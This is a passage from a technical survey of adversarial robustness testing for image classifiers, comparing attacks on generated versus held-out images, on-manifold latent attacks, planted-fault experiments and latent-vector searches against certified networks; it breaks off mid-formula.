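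The score also varied by class. Cats had the lowest score on 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and cars had the highest on ten. A test with too many cats would therefore make most of these networks look worse, so a tester comparing generated images with a balanced held-out set should request each class equally often.

### Attacked error on generated and held-out photographs

The attacks in Li and colleagues' study are more informative than the score because they allow a comparison between generated and held-out images, which Zhang and colleagues' test does not. The held-out rates come from RobustBench, which uses CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The generated rates come from 500 images generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN. Both measurements use AutoAttack with an l2 limit of 0.5. The table shows error rates, converted from accuracy, for four of the 17 networks, along with the overall average.

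| Network | Attacked error, held-out | Attacked error, generated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, trained with extra real images | 17.7% | 12.8% | −4.9 points |
| Rebuffi, trained with diffusion images | 19.6% | 9.4% | −10.2 points |
| Sehwag, small network | 25.6% | 11.4% | −14.2 points |
| Ding | 33.9% | 22.4% | −11.5 points |
| Average of all 17 | 25.2% | 14.4% | −10.8 points |

All 17 networks had a lower attacked error on the generated images than on the held-out images. With 500 images, the margin of error is about 3 points for each network, so chance doesn't explain the average difference of 10.8 points. Wrong intended labels don't explain it either, since they normally raise the measured error. The generated photographs were probably easier than the held-out ones, with clearer and more typical objects. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include clean error on the same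 generated images, which would show how much of the difference existed before the attack.

They also computed the GREAT Score on 500 held-out CIFAR-10 images. The average over the 17 networks was 0.29, compared with 0.34 on generated images. Generated images gave a higher score for 15 networks and an identical one for the other two. The rankings from the two kinds of image have a correlation of 0.97, so using a generator made very little difference to which networks scored well. (Shah and colleagues' scores are much closer to the held-out set of values than to the generated one, so they shouldn't count as an independent check on generated images.)

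Rankings under attack changed more, and training data may be one reason. The four networks with the lowest attacked error on generated images had all trained partly on images from a generator. They ranked third, fourth, sixth and eleventh on the held-out images. A different generator produced the test images, but training on generated images may help a network classify such images in general. The first two rows of the table show the same pattern, with the network trained on extra real images doing better on held-out photographs and the one trained on diffusion images doing better on generated ones.

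On ImageNet, four of the five networks had a higher error under attack on the generated images than on the held-out images, by 6 to 9 points. This comparison is less reliable because RobustBench uses an l-infinity limit for these networks, while Li and colleagues describe their attacks in terms of l2. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to generate and easy to confuse, so more of the errors could come from images that don't match their intended labels.

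On CIFAR-10, a tester using this attack would have found more errors by starting from held-out images than from generated ones. The generated images could still reveal new faults despite their lower rate, but the comparison gives no evidence that they do.

### How stable the rankings are

The rank correlation between networks' results under attack on held-out and generated images is 0.73, and it may be this low partly because there are few generated images. Neighbouring networks in the held-out ranking differ by 1 point on average, so a test with a 3-point margin of error would reorder many of them even if it used held-out images. The four weakest networks come last, in the same order, in both rankings. Among the other 13, the correlation is 0.39. Running AutoAttack on 500 random held-out images would show how much of the disagreement comes from sample size.

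Li and colleagues argue that attack rankings are unstable even with many real images. They ranked ImageNet networks on 10,000 images chosen at random from 50,000, repeated this 100 times, and report a correlation with the full ranking of 0.907 ± 0.0256. If they used the same five networks, a correlation of 0.9 means that two neighbours swapped places, and 1.0 means that none did. If 0.0256 is a standard deviation, one swap in each of 93 trials and none in the other seven would produce exactly the reported figures. But a random sample should put two networks in the correct order more often than not. A swap in 93% of trials suggests that something other than the choice of images differed between the two rankings, such as the attack settings or the way the images were prepared.

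The choice of l2 limit also affects the rankings. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack's rankings at limits of 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.95.

### New photographs without a generator

Collecting new real images is another way to look for errors that the original test set misses. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took photographs from the same sources as the originals and repeated the labelling procedure as closely as they could.

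Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. These drops were far larger than the one on the reconstructed MNIST digits, which came from the same original collection as the official test set.

Years of tuning networks on the same test images could have caused such a drop. If so, the newest networks should have suffered most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images followed the line

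new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

so each extra point on the original test was worth 1.69 points on the new one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, even though the two sets had nearly the same origin.

They tested this by choosing ImageNet photographs in three ways. Paid workers had selected the candidate images that showed the requested class. The share of workers who select an image roughly measures how clearly it shows the class.

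| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. This gap is larger than the average difference between generated and held-out CIFAR-10 images under attack. A generator that tends to produce clear, typical objects could lower the error rate in the same way as selecting photographs that nearly everyone recognises.

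Recht and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what the line predicts from its accuracy on the original ones, so its resistance to small perturbations gave it no extra protection against slightly harder photographs. This is only one network, but the result suggests that perturbing known images and testing on new ones can expose different weaknesses.

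### Adversarial examples and test-set overfitting

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, used attacks on held-out images to check whether a network had adapted to its test set, which the images alone do not reveal. They shifted each correctly classified ImageNet photograph by up to five pixels, looking for a shift that caused a mistake, and left misclassified photographs unchanged.

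Counting all the resulting mistakes would give the attacked error, which is much higher than the ordinary error. To recover an estimate of the ordinary error, they gave each mistake a weight of

1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of neighbouring images that the attack would turn into this one. Suppose that four shifted versions of a photograph are equally common, and that the classifier gets only one wrong. Its ordinary error on them is 25%. The attack turns the three correct versions into the wrong one, so all four are now mistakes. Each has a weight of 1/(1 + 3), which brings the estimate back to 25%.

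If the network had adapted to a test set that contained only the three correct versions, the ordinary test error would be zero. The weighted estimate would still be 25%, and the difference would reveal the problem. The weights assume that a shifted photograph is as likely to occur as the original, so the method doesn't suit MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose objects are more or less centred.

Using ImageNet's 1.27 million training images, the method detected with 99.9994% confidence that the network VGG16 had adapted to them. It found no sign of adaptation to the test images in VGG16 or in 120 trained copies of another network. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the method also failed to detect adaptation to the training set when it used training samples about as small as the test set.

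The same conversion isn't available for a PGD attack on generated images. A tester would need to know how likely each perturbed image is and how many other images the attack would turn into it. Without these weights, the error rate under attack is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

### Recent studies

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report clean and attacked error on both generated and held-out images with the same classifier and attack. Shah and colleagues' work is on a similar subject but is designed to avoid attacks. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches a GAN's latent vectors for images that a classifier gets wrong, repeatedly varying the vectors and keeping the most successful ones. The search produced apparent errors for all ten digits, with a success rate of up to 35%. To tell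 whether the generator helped, we would need the success rate of a comparable search around held-out digits and human checks of the labels of the images found.

### What information a generator can add

There is a general argument against expecting much from generated test images. A generator computes its output from random numbers and from what it learned in training. The random numbers contain no information about how people write digits. Anything the images reveal about handwriting must therefore come from the training data or from assumptions in the generator's design. Information theory has a formal version, the data-processing inequality. If W stands for the facts about handwriting, D for the training data and X for the generated images, then

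I(W; X) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds however many images the generator draws.

Unlike a generated image, each held-out image is a new observation. If none of the training digits was a 7 with a crossbar, a held-out set might contain one and reveal the omission. A generator might draw a crossed 7 by chance, but its training data would contain no evidence that people write them. It is also likely to reproduce the habits of whoever selected its training images. A generator trained on the original CIFAR-10 would have had no information about the slightly harder photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images and privacy, describes an attack that tries to identify a generator's training images by comparing them with its output, on the assumption that the output closely resembles them.

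If a generator was trained on more data than the classifier, it can add information that the classifier's developers lacked. The benefit then comes from the additional data, which the developers could also have used directly.

A tester wants to learn about the classifier, and running it on a generated image reveals a new fact about it even if the image contains no new fact about the world. The classifier's developers know all of its parameters, but they don't know what label it will give an image until they run it. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, already knew the correct label of every point on their concentric spheres, but they still learned something about their classifier by searching for its errors.

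Li and colleagues used generated faces to test six online face-recognition services that classify gender. They generated 500 faces with glasses and 500 without, which avoided the need to collect photographs of real people. All six services had lower GREAT Scores for faces with glasses. When they attacked one service, DeepFace, with the gradient-free Square Attack, its accuracy was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. The labels came from another classifier, so some of the difference could be due to that classifier's errors on faces with glasses.

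Training experiments also suggest that a generator can make better use of its data than a classifier does. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on different images and tested on real ones. Accuracy was 92.5% with real training images, 91.6% with images from the best diffusion model, and 95.4% with both. The generated images alone were slightly worse than the real ones, as we would expect from the argument about information, but adding them to the real images removed more than a third of the errors. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that diffusion images also improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when the classifier learns from the diffusion model's internal representations as well.

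These gains are consistent with the inequality, which limits the information in the generated images, because a classifier may not extract all the information in its own training data. If a generator has learned a regularity that the classifier missed, the generated images and their intended labels can expose the mistake. Better training results are only indirect evidence of this, since extra images can also help by making a network less likely to memorise the real ones.

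The reply also applies to perturbed held-out images, since they too are new inputs for the classifier. Generated images offer more than perturbed held-out images only when they are far from every held-out image, and the intended labels of those distant images depend most on what the generator has learned.

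## Experiments in which the right answer or the fault is known

Two experiments depend less on a generator's intended labels. In one, a simple program draws every image, so the researchers know the correct label and can tell whether the program could have drawn an altered image. In the other, the researchers build a fault into the classifier and see whether a search exposes it.

### Letters from a known process

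Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google Fonts. Their program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws the result on a 28-by-28 grid. Six numbers control the transformation: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for the scale and the rotation. Together with the letter and the font, they determine every pixel. The data manifold is therefore exactly the set of images that the program can draw, and the correct label is the letter it drew. (A reader might still dispute a few labels. The program can rotate letters by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs.)

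An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered image that the process could have produced, whose correct label is unchanged, and that the classifier gets wrong. An off-manifold adversarial example is one that the process could not have produced. Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable one for the altered image. If every image is a single pixel, with brightness 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, raising a pixel from 0 to 0.1 changes a perfect classifier's answer. The new answer is correct, so the altered image isn't an adversarial example.

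### The pixel attack and the latent attack

The pixel attack is PGD in the form described earlier. It looks for a change δ to the pixels that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

The latent attack changes the numbers that the program starts from. If dec is the program and z the list of transformation numbers behind an image, the attack looks for a change ζ that maximises

L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

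The letter and the font stay fixed, so the attack can tilt or stretch an E but can't turn it into an F. Both attacks take up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes.

The two limits have the same value, but one is in units of brightness and the other is on the scale of the latent numbers. A higher success rate for one attack would therefore mean little, but it is still possible to compare how each rate changes as the classifier becomes more accurate.

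### Leaving the manifold at right angles

To find out how far the pixel attack strays from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues took each attacked image x̃ and searched for the closest image π(x̃) that the program could draw with the same letter and font. The distance to the manifold is then

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂

If a perturbation with an l2 length of 5 ran along the manifold, the perturbed image's distance from the manifold would be 0. At 45 degrees to the manifold, the distance would be about 3.5, and at right angles it would be 5. For more than 4,000 successful attacks on FONTS, the distance was almost the full length of the perturbation, and the closest image on the manifold was nearly always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at right angles. The result was similar on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each digit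 by a flat surface through 50 of its nearest neighbours.

They also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on realistic images. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the image off it. This reasoning fails near a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, because the loss must rise somewhere along the manifold on the way to that image.

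The attacked images are clearly off the manifold, but so is almost any image with a small change to its pixels, so the right angle is not very remarkable. With the letter and font fixed, the manifold has only six directions out of 784. Random noise would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length in those six directions, and its distance to the manifold would be about 99.6% of its length. With the 50 directions used for EMNIST, the distance would still be about 97%. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which measures the angle between a classifier's gradient and a generator's surface, also stresses that random vectors must be the baseline for such comparisons. The norm limit also restricts movement along the manifold. Moving a letter sideways by one pixel turns some pixels at its edge from black to white, so a limit of 0.3 permits a shift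 of only about a third of a pixel.

### Which attack follows the test error

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount of data. They measured each network's test error and the success rate of each of the two attacks, which is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

More training data lowered both the test error and the latent attack's success rate, and the two were strongly related. The pixel attack's success rate barely changed, except with adversarial training on pixel-perturbed images, where more data lowered both that rate and the test error.

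The pixel attack succeeded almost every time on the study's fully connected networks, whatever their test error. A success rate that close to 100% has almost no room to rise, which could hide a relationship with test error. But the rate was also roughly flat under two l2 attacks that succeeded less often, so this limit probably doesn't fully explain the result. The pattern also held for two larger network designs, ResNet-13 and VGG.

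Even when the attack's success rate is constant, the attacked error still depends somewhat on the test error, because it also counts mistakes made before the attack. For example, if the success rate were 90%, cutting the test error from 20% to 5% would lower the attacked error only from 92% to 90.5%.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that resistance to on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as accuracy on new data. An on-manifold error is an image that the program could have generated, so a large enough random test would eventually find errors of the same kind. That test may need to be very large. In the spheres experiment, a gradient search found on-manifold errors after 20 million random tests had found none. The test error may predict the search's success rate, but the search also finds particular images that the classifier gets wrong.

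Those images are useful for training. In on-manifold adversarial training, the latent attack alters training images to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. On FONTS, this lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. Training on pixel-perturbed images raised the test error, and the network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

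### When a generator replaces the program

Real datasets don't come with a program that generates their images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. The encoder finds the latent vector for a test image, the attack changes that vector, and the decoder generates an image from the changed vector.

| Dataset | Source of the altered images | Link between latent attack and test error | Benefit of on-manifold training |
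|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | The program itself | Strong | Large |
| EMNIST digits | Learned generators | Strong | Smaller, still significant |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | Learned generators | Weaker | Mostly lost |
| CelebA (faces, labelled male or female) | Learned generators | Present, but most images are unrealistic | Mostly lost |

On the digits, the attack made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. Stutz and colleagues think the relationship weakened on Fashion-MNIST because the generated images were not close enough to the mistakes that the classifier makes on real images. The problem seems to be the generators rather than the idea of searching the manifold. When Stutz and colleagues searched over shifts, rotations and similar transformations of the real Fashion-MNIST images, training on the results improved accuracy again, and by more than training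 on random transformations did.

Using a separate generator for each class also keeps the label fixed. When Stutz and colleagues instead trained one generator on all the classes, they lowered the limit on latent perturbations from 0.3 to 0.1 to protect the labels. Some altered images still crossed into another class, and training on them made the classifier slightly less accurate. A tester using such a generator would record some of the classifier's correct answers as errors.

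### Later work on the manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation of why a classifier is so easy to fool by leaving the image manifold. In their account, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole manifold during training, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a boundary for lying just above or below the manifold, because no training images are there. A short step off the manifold therefore crosses the boundary, whereas reaching a real image of another class would require moving much farther along the manifold. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the shortest route to an error then runs partly along the manifold. This would explain why perturbations that fool robust networks often look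 a little like the wrong class.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) dispute how much of the problem lies off the manifold. They attacked the same networks by perturbing pixels and by perturbing a generator's latent vectors. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training images | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
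|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Pixel-perturbed | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Latent-perturbed | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both kinds of perturbation | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the latent attack succeeded more often than the pixel attack, but the two attacks' limits are in different units, and they acknowledge that the latent attack can move an image far from the original. On MNIST, the ordinary network did better under the latent attack than under the pixel attack. The more informative result, in the second and third rows, is that training against one attack gave little protection from the other. We would expect this if the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, as Stutz and colleagues believe.

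Xiao and colleagues also compared attacks under equal limits. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and least, and restricted an l2 attack to 500 of the 3,072. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy when the attack used the directions of greatest variation and 22% when it used those of least variation. So common kinds of variation can be at least as damaging as rare ones. The first attack is only loosely "on-manifold", though. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions. If that is roughly right, most changes within a flat space of 500 directions would still lead off the manifold.

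More recent measurements generally agree that pixel attacks lead away from realistic images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses a diffusion model to estimate how strongly an image would have to be pulled towards more typical data, and finds that larger perturbations require a stronger pull. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines the internal representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that attacks shift these representations in directions that are rare for clean images.

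### A hidden weakness or irrelevant inputs?

The flat success rate of the pixel attack may mean that the attack measures a weakness that test error does not detect, or that it measures behaviour on inputs that never occur, which test error should not include.

For the first reading, the best evidence comes from classifiers that differ in robustness but not in test error. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on artificial two-class data. After 100 passes through the data it classified every training and test point correctly, yet with more training its boundary kept moving farther from the points. They attribute this to gradient descent, which learns slowly from features that vary little. Suppose a classifier has to separate birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and is enough to classify most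 examples, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires a feature such as the beak. The network can find a boundary that uses the beak just enough to get every example right long before it finds one with a wide margin. The two boundaries give the same test error, but smaller perturbations can cross the first.

The weakness is also widespread. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each one in which the boundary was close. It was usually close in the directions between these as well, so the errors aren't isolated. The distance to the boundary depended much more on the training method than on test accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by starting from random noise and adjusting it until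 a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Across 18 networks, those whose classes spread over fewer directions tended to be more accurate under attack.

These inputs can occur in practice, because attackers can create them and dirt, blur or a faulty camera can take an image off the manifold of a clean dataset. People can read most of the resulting images, so the classifier's answers are errors by the definition used from the start.

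There is also a strong case for the second reading. In EMNIST, some background pixels are the same in every image. A perturbation that changes them produces an image with zero probability under the process that made the data, so errors on such images add nothing to the expected error. Blur and dirt in real images are unlikely to reproduce a PGD perturbation, which is one precise pattern out of an enormous number, and training on random noise instead of such perturbations did little for the classifiers of Stutz and colleagues. The patterns also tend to be specific to one network. When Stutz and colleagues tried one network's pixel perturbations on another, success rates sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes such failures to the off-manifold part of the perturbation, which it treats as an artefact of the network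 under attack, and suppresses that part so that attacks transfer better.

The right reading depends on where the classifier will be used. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the pixel attack measures a danger that test error doesn't measure, but if the inputs come from the same source as the test set, the latent attack is more relevant. Either way, off-manifold directions exist around held-out images as well as generated ones, so a tester can explore them without a generator. In these experiments, the generator is useful for moving along the manifold, which a pixel attack with a fixed latent vector doesn't do.

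### Eight planted faults

FONTS shows which attack follows the error rate, but a tester may care more about finding a particular fault. Dunn and colleagues planted eight faults in ImageNet classifiers to see whether a search with a generator would reveal them. Each fault made a classifier separate two similar classes by an irrelevant feature. For example, they made one classifier rely on the weather by training it on several hundred photographs, with a building labelled "palace" under a clear sky and "castle" under a cloudy one.

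The search started from an image generated by BigGAN that the classifier labelled as intended. It then changed values in the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control features such as position, shape and background, until the classifier confidently gave the other label. Dunn and colleagues made 100 such tests in each direction for each fault. They looked at every pair of original and changed images and counted the tests in which the irrelevant feature had visibly changed in the expected way, such as clouds appearing over a palace.

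| Planted rule | First label changed to second | Second label changed to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver or ballpoint pen, by direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on right, cup with handle on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
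| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

Every fault showed up in some tests, although the search aimed only at changing the label and used no information about the planted rule. The generator limited what the search could reveal. Dunn and colleagues suggest that BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves, which would explain the low rate in one direction for the last fault.

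The percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. Turning an alp into a volcano might weaken the colours even if the classifier had no planted fault, because of how the generator draws volcanoes. Dunn and colleagues ran the same search on EfficientNet-B4, an accurate classifier without planted faults, and report that its errors didn't follow such simple rules, but they give no percentages. They also did the counting themselves, knowing which feature to look for, and acknowledge that this involved some subjective judgement.

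They put the detection rate of pixel attacks at 0% by argument, without measuring it. They reason that an invisible change can't make clouds appear, so it can't reveal reliance on clouds. This is convincing for most of the faults. An l2 limit of 3, which they cite as typical, allows an average change of about 0.003 per colour value in a 512-by-512 image, less than one brightness level out of 256. The argument is less convincing for the alp and the volcano. Under the l-infinity limit they cite, 16/255, an attack can bring a pixel's strongest and weakest colour values closer together by up to 0.125, which could noticeably weaken the colours. The alp and volcano fault had the highest detection rate, and running PGD on that classifier would have tested the claim.

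Held-out photographs could reveal all eight faults. To confirm that the training had worked, Dunn and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of real images that broke the planted rule, such as castles under clear skies. Somebody has to suspect the rule to collect such a set, whereas the generator produced its examples without being given the rule. An ordinary test set might also contain enough castles under clear skies to raise the error rate for that class, but Dunn and colleagues don't report how the faulty classifiers did on one.

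### Do the two searches find the same faults?

Outside such an experiment, nobody knows which rule a classifier follows, so Dunn and colleagues used an indirect test. They made two sets of images that fooled an ordinary classifier, one by changing pixels and the other by changing features in the generator. They showed both sets to two networks trained to resist pixel perturbations. If the two kinds of image exposed the same faults, this training should have helped equally with both.

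| Classifier that the images were made to fool | Robust network's training | Correct on pixel tests | Correct on feature tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Against l2 changes | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Against l-infinity changes | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Against l2 changes | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | Against l-infinity changes | 32% | 22% |

The robust networks did better on the pixel tests in all four comparisons, by 29 points for EfficientNet-B4 and by 10 or 11 for ResNet50. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the robust networks misclassified the ResNet50 pixel tests more often because they share ResNet50's design.

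Wrong labels could account for part of the difference. In earlier work by the same group, people judged that only about 80% of the feature tests kept their original label. If so, even a perfect classifier would score about 80% on them. Counting only the tests with correct labels would raise the robust networks' scores from 27% to at most about 34% for EfficientNet-B4, and from 25% to about 31% for ResNet50. The difference would still be large for EfficientNet-B4 but would shrink to about 5 points for ResNet50.

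The feature tests also contained much larger changes. All 1,000 generated images that were checked had changed by more than the usual pixel limits allow, so the robust networks had been trained to withstand only a small part of that change. The comparison also lacks a second ordinary network. Stutz and colleagues found that pixel perturbations often fail on networks other than the one they were made for, so a second ordinary network might also have classified many of the pixel tests correctly. In that case, the robust networks' better scores would be weak evidence about the effect of their training or about which faults the tests expose.

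## Attacks that change the content of the generated image

Adding noise to a generated 7 produces the same 7 with grey specks on it. A tester can also use the generator to change the digit itself, either by searching for a latent vector whose image the classifier gets wrong or by retraining the generator to draw such images. These attacks don't limit how far a pixel can change, so the intended label is right only if the generator still draws the requested digit.

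### Searching the latent vector

Song and colleagues begin with a random latent vector z⁰ and a requested label y. They then adjust the vector by gradient descent to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y)), where t is a chosen wrong label and f(t | x) is the probability that the classifier gives it for image x. This term falls as the classifier approaches the mistake.
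- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which penalises any of the m latent numbers that move more than ε from their starting values.
- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)), where c is a second classifier that learns alongside the generator. This term stays low as long as c recognises the requested digit.

With ε = 0.1, moving one latent number by 0.05 adds no penalty, and moving it by 0.4 adds 0.3/m. Without this penalty, every search for a misread 7 might end at the same 7. The penalty is a soft limit, so the vector can move further if that lowers the other terms enough.

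L₂ replaces a human judge during the search, which works only where c and f make different mistakes. If both misread crossed 7s, L₂ penalizes them, so the method is less likely to find errors that the two classifiers share. Song and colleagues trained c and the generator on all of MNIST, including the test digits, but trained the classifiers they attacked only on the training digits. Some of the errors the search finds could therefore come from information that is also in the test digits.

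### Success against certified networks

Song and colleagues used this search to make 1,000 images of each digit for each of two certified networks, accepting any wrong label. The success rate is the share of these images that people recognised as the requested digit.

| Certified network | Highest possible success of an attack within ε = 0.1 | Success of the latent search |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 35.0% | 86.6% |
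| Wong and Kolter | 5.8% | 88.8% |

The digit 1 was by far the hardest to attack, with success rates of 48.3% and 57.3%, perhaps because a single stroke can vary in only a few ways before it turns into something else.

The results don't contradict either certificate, as Song and colleagues say. A newly drawn digit is almost never within the certified distance of a known one. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) checked ten generated digits picked for their resemblance to training images. The smallest l-infinity distance they found between one of these digits and a training image was 0.84.

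The two columns also have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of all the digits in a test set, while the 88.8% is a share of only the images that the network misclassified, since the search returns no others. Suppose a classifier misreads one generated digit in 100,000, a clean error of 0.001% on generated images, and the search reaches such a digit from every starting point. If people accept 89% of the images it returns, the success rate is 89%. A classifier that misread one digit in ten could have the same success rate.

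The success rate mainly measures how reliably the generator still produces the requested content when the attack changes its latent vector. To get a figure comparable to a classifier's error rate under attack, a tester would have to set a maximum distance in the latent space and measure the share of random starting vectors that have a real error within that distance. That figure could fall when the classifier improves.

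A tester can also find errors that these certificates don't cover without using a generator. Song and colleagues raised the limit of an ordinary PGD attack until it did about as well as the latent search. The attack needed an ε of 0.31 to reach a success rate of 86.0% on the first network, but only 0.2 to reach 83.5% on Wong and Kolter's. The generated images did look more natural. When people were asked to pick the artificial image from a pair, they spotted the PGD images made for Wong and Kolter's network 87.6% of the time and the generated ones 78.2%.

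### What pixel noise adds

Song and colleagues also let the search add noise to the image, which makes it possible to ask whether pixel perturbations find anything extra once the content can vary. The altered image is

g(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

where τ holds one adjustable number for each pixel value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than ε, and the search can adjust z and τ together without a projection step. Holding z fixed and adjusting only τ would give the attack on generated images described earlier.

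They tried both versions on adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST, for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and for the CelebA faces.

| Dataset | PGD on existing images | Latent search | Latent search with noise | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.03 |

The evaluation used 100 images for each combination of requested and wrong label, or 9,000 for each digit dataset and 200 for the faces. The difference between the two versions therefore has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point for digits and 6 for faces. Only the gain on SVHN is clearly larger than chance would explain.

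That gain shows only that more of the images kept their intended label, not that noise exposed more errors, because every image in both columns fools the classifier. More images may have kept their label because noise helped fool the classifier, so the search could leave the digit closer to its original shape. To measure how many errors noise adds, we would need to know how often each version of the search succeeded from a random start, and how far the latent vector had to move. The table also lacks a column for noise alone on generated images.

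Noise made a larger difference when Song and colleagues tested the images on other classifiers. They took the MNIST images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and measured the other classifiers' accuracy on them. The table gives the corresponding error rates.

| Classifier | Ordinary test digits | Changed content | Changed content and noise |
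|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, certified | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Wong and Kolter, certified | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

These are proper error rates on images with checked labels, and they are more informative than the success rates. Noise raised the error rates of four of the five classifiers by 9 to 21 points. The noise limit of 0.3 is three times what Wong and Kolter trained their network to withstand, so their network's jump to 37.0% isn't surprising. Random noise of the same size might also have caused some of these errors, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the search for harmful noise contributed.

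The two certified networks performed clearly worst when only the content was changed. They also had the highest error on ordinary digits, so they may be weaker classifiers that make more errors on unusual handwriting. Resistance to pixel changes doesn't seem to be the cause in general, because the adversarially trained ResNet performed about as well as the ordinary one.

The errors were also fairly specific to the network under attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training correctly classified 95.1% of the images in which only the content had changed.

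### Retraining the generator

A latent search leaves the generator unchanged, but Dunn and colleagues retrain it to produce images the classifier gets wrong without any further search. Training a new generator for realism and deception at once was difficult because the gradients for the two goals ended up pointing in almost exactly opposite directions.

They got around this by training the generator normally first, then continuing with a combined loss:

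s(realism loss) · s(attack loss)

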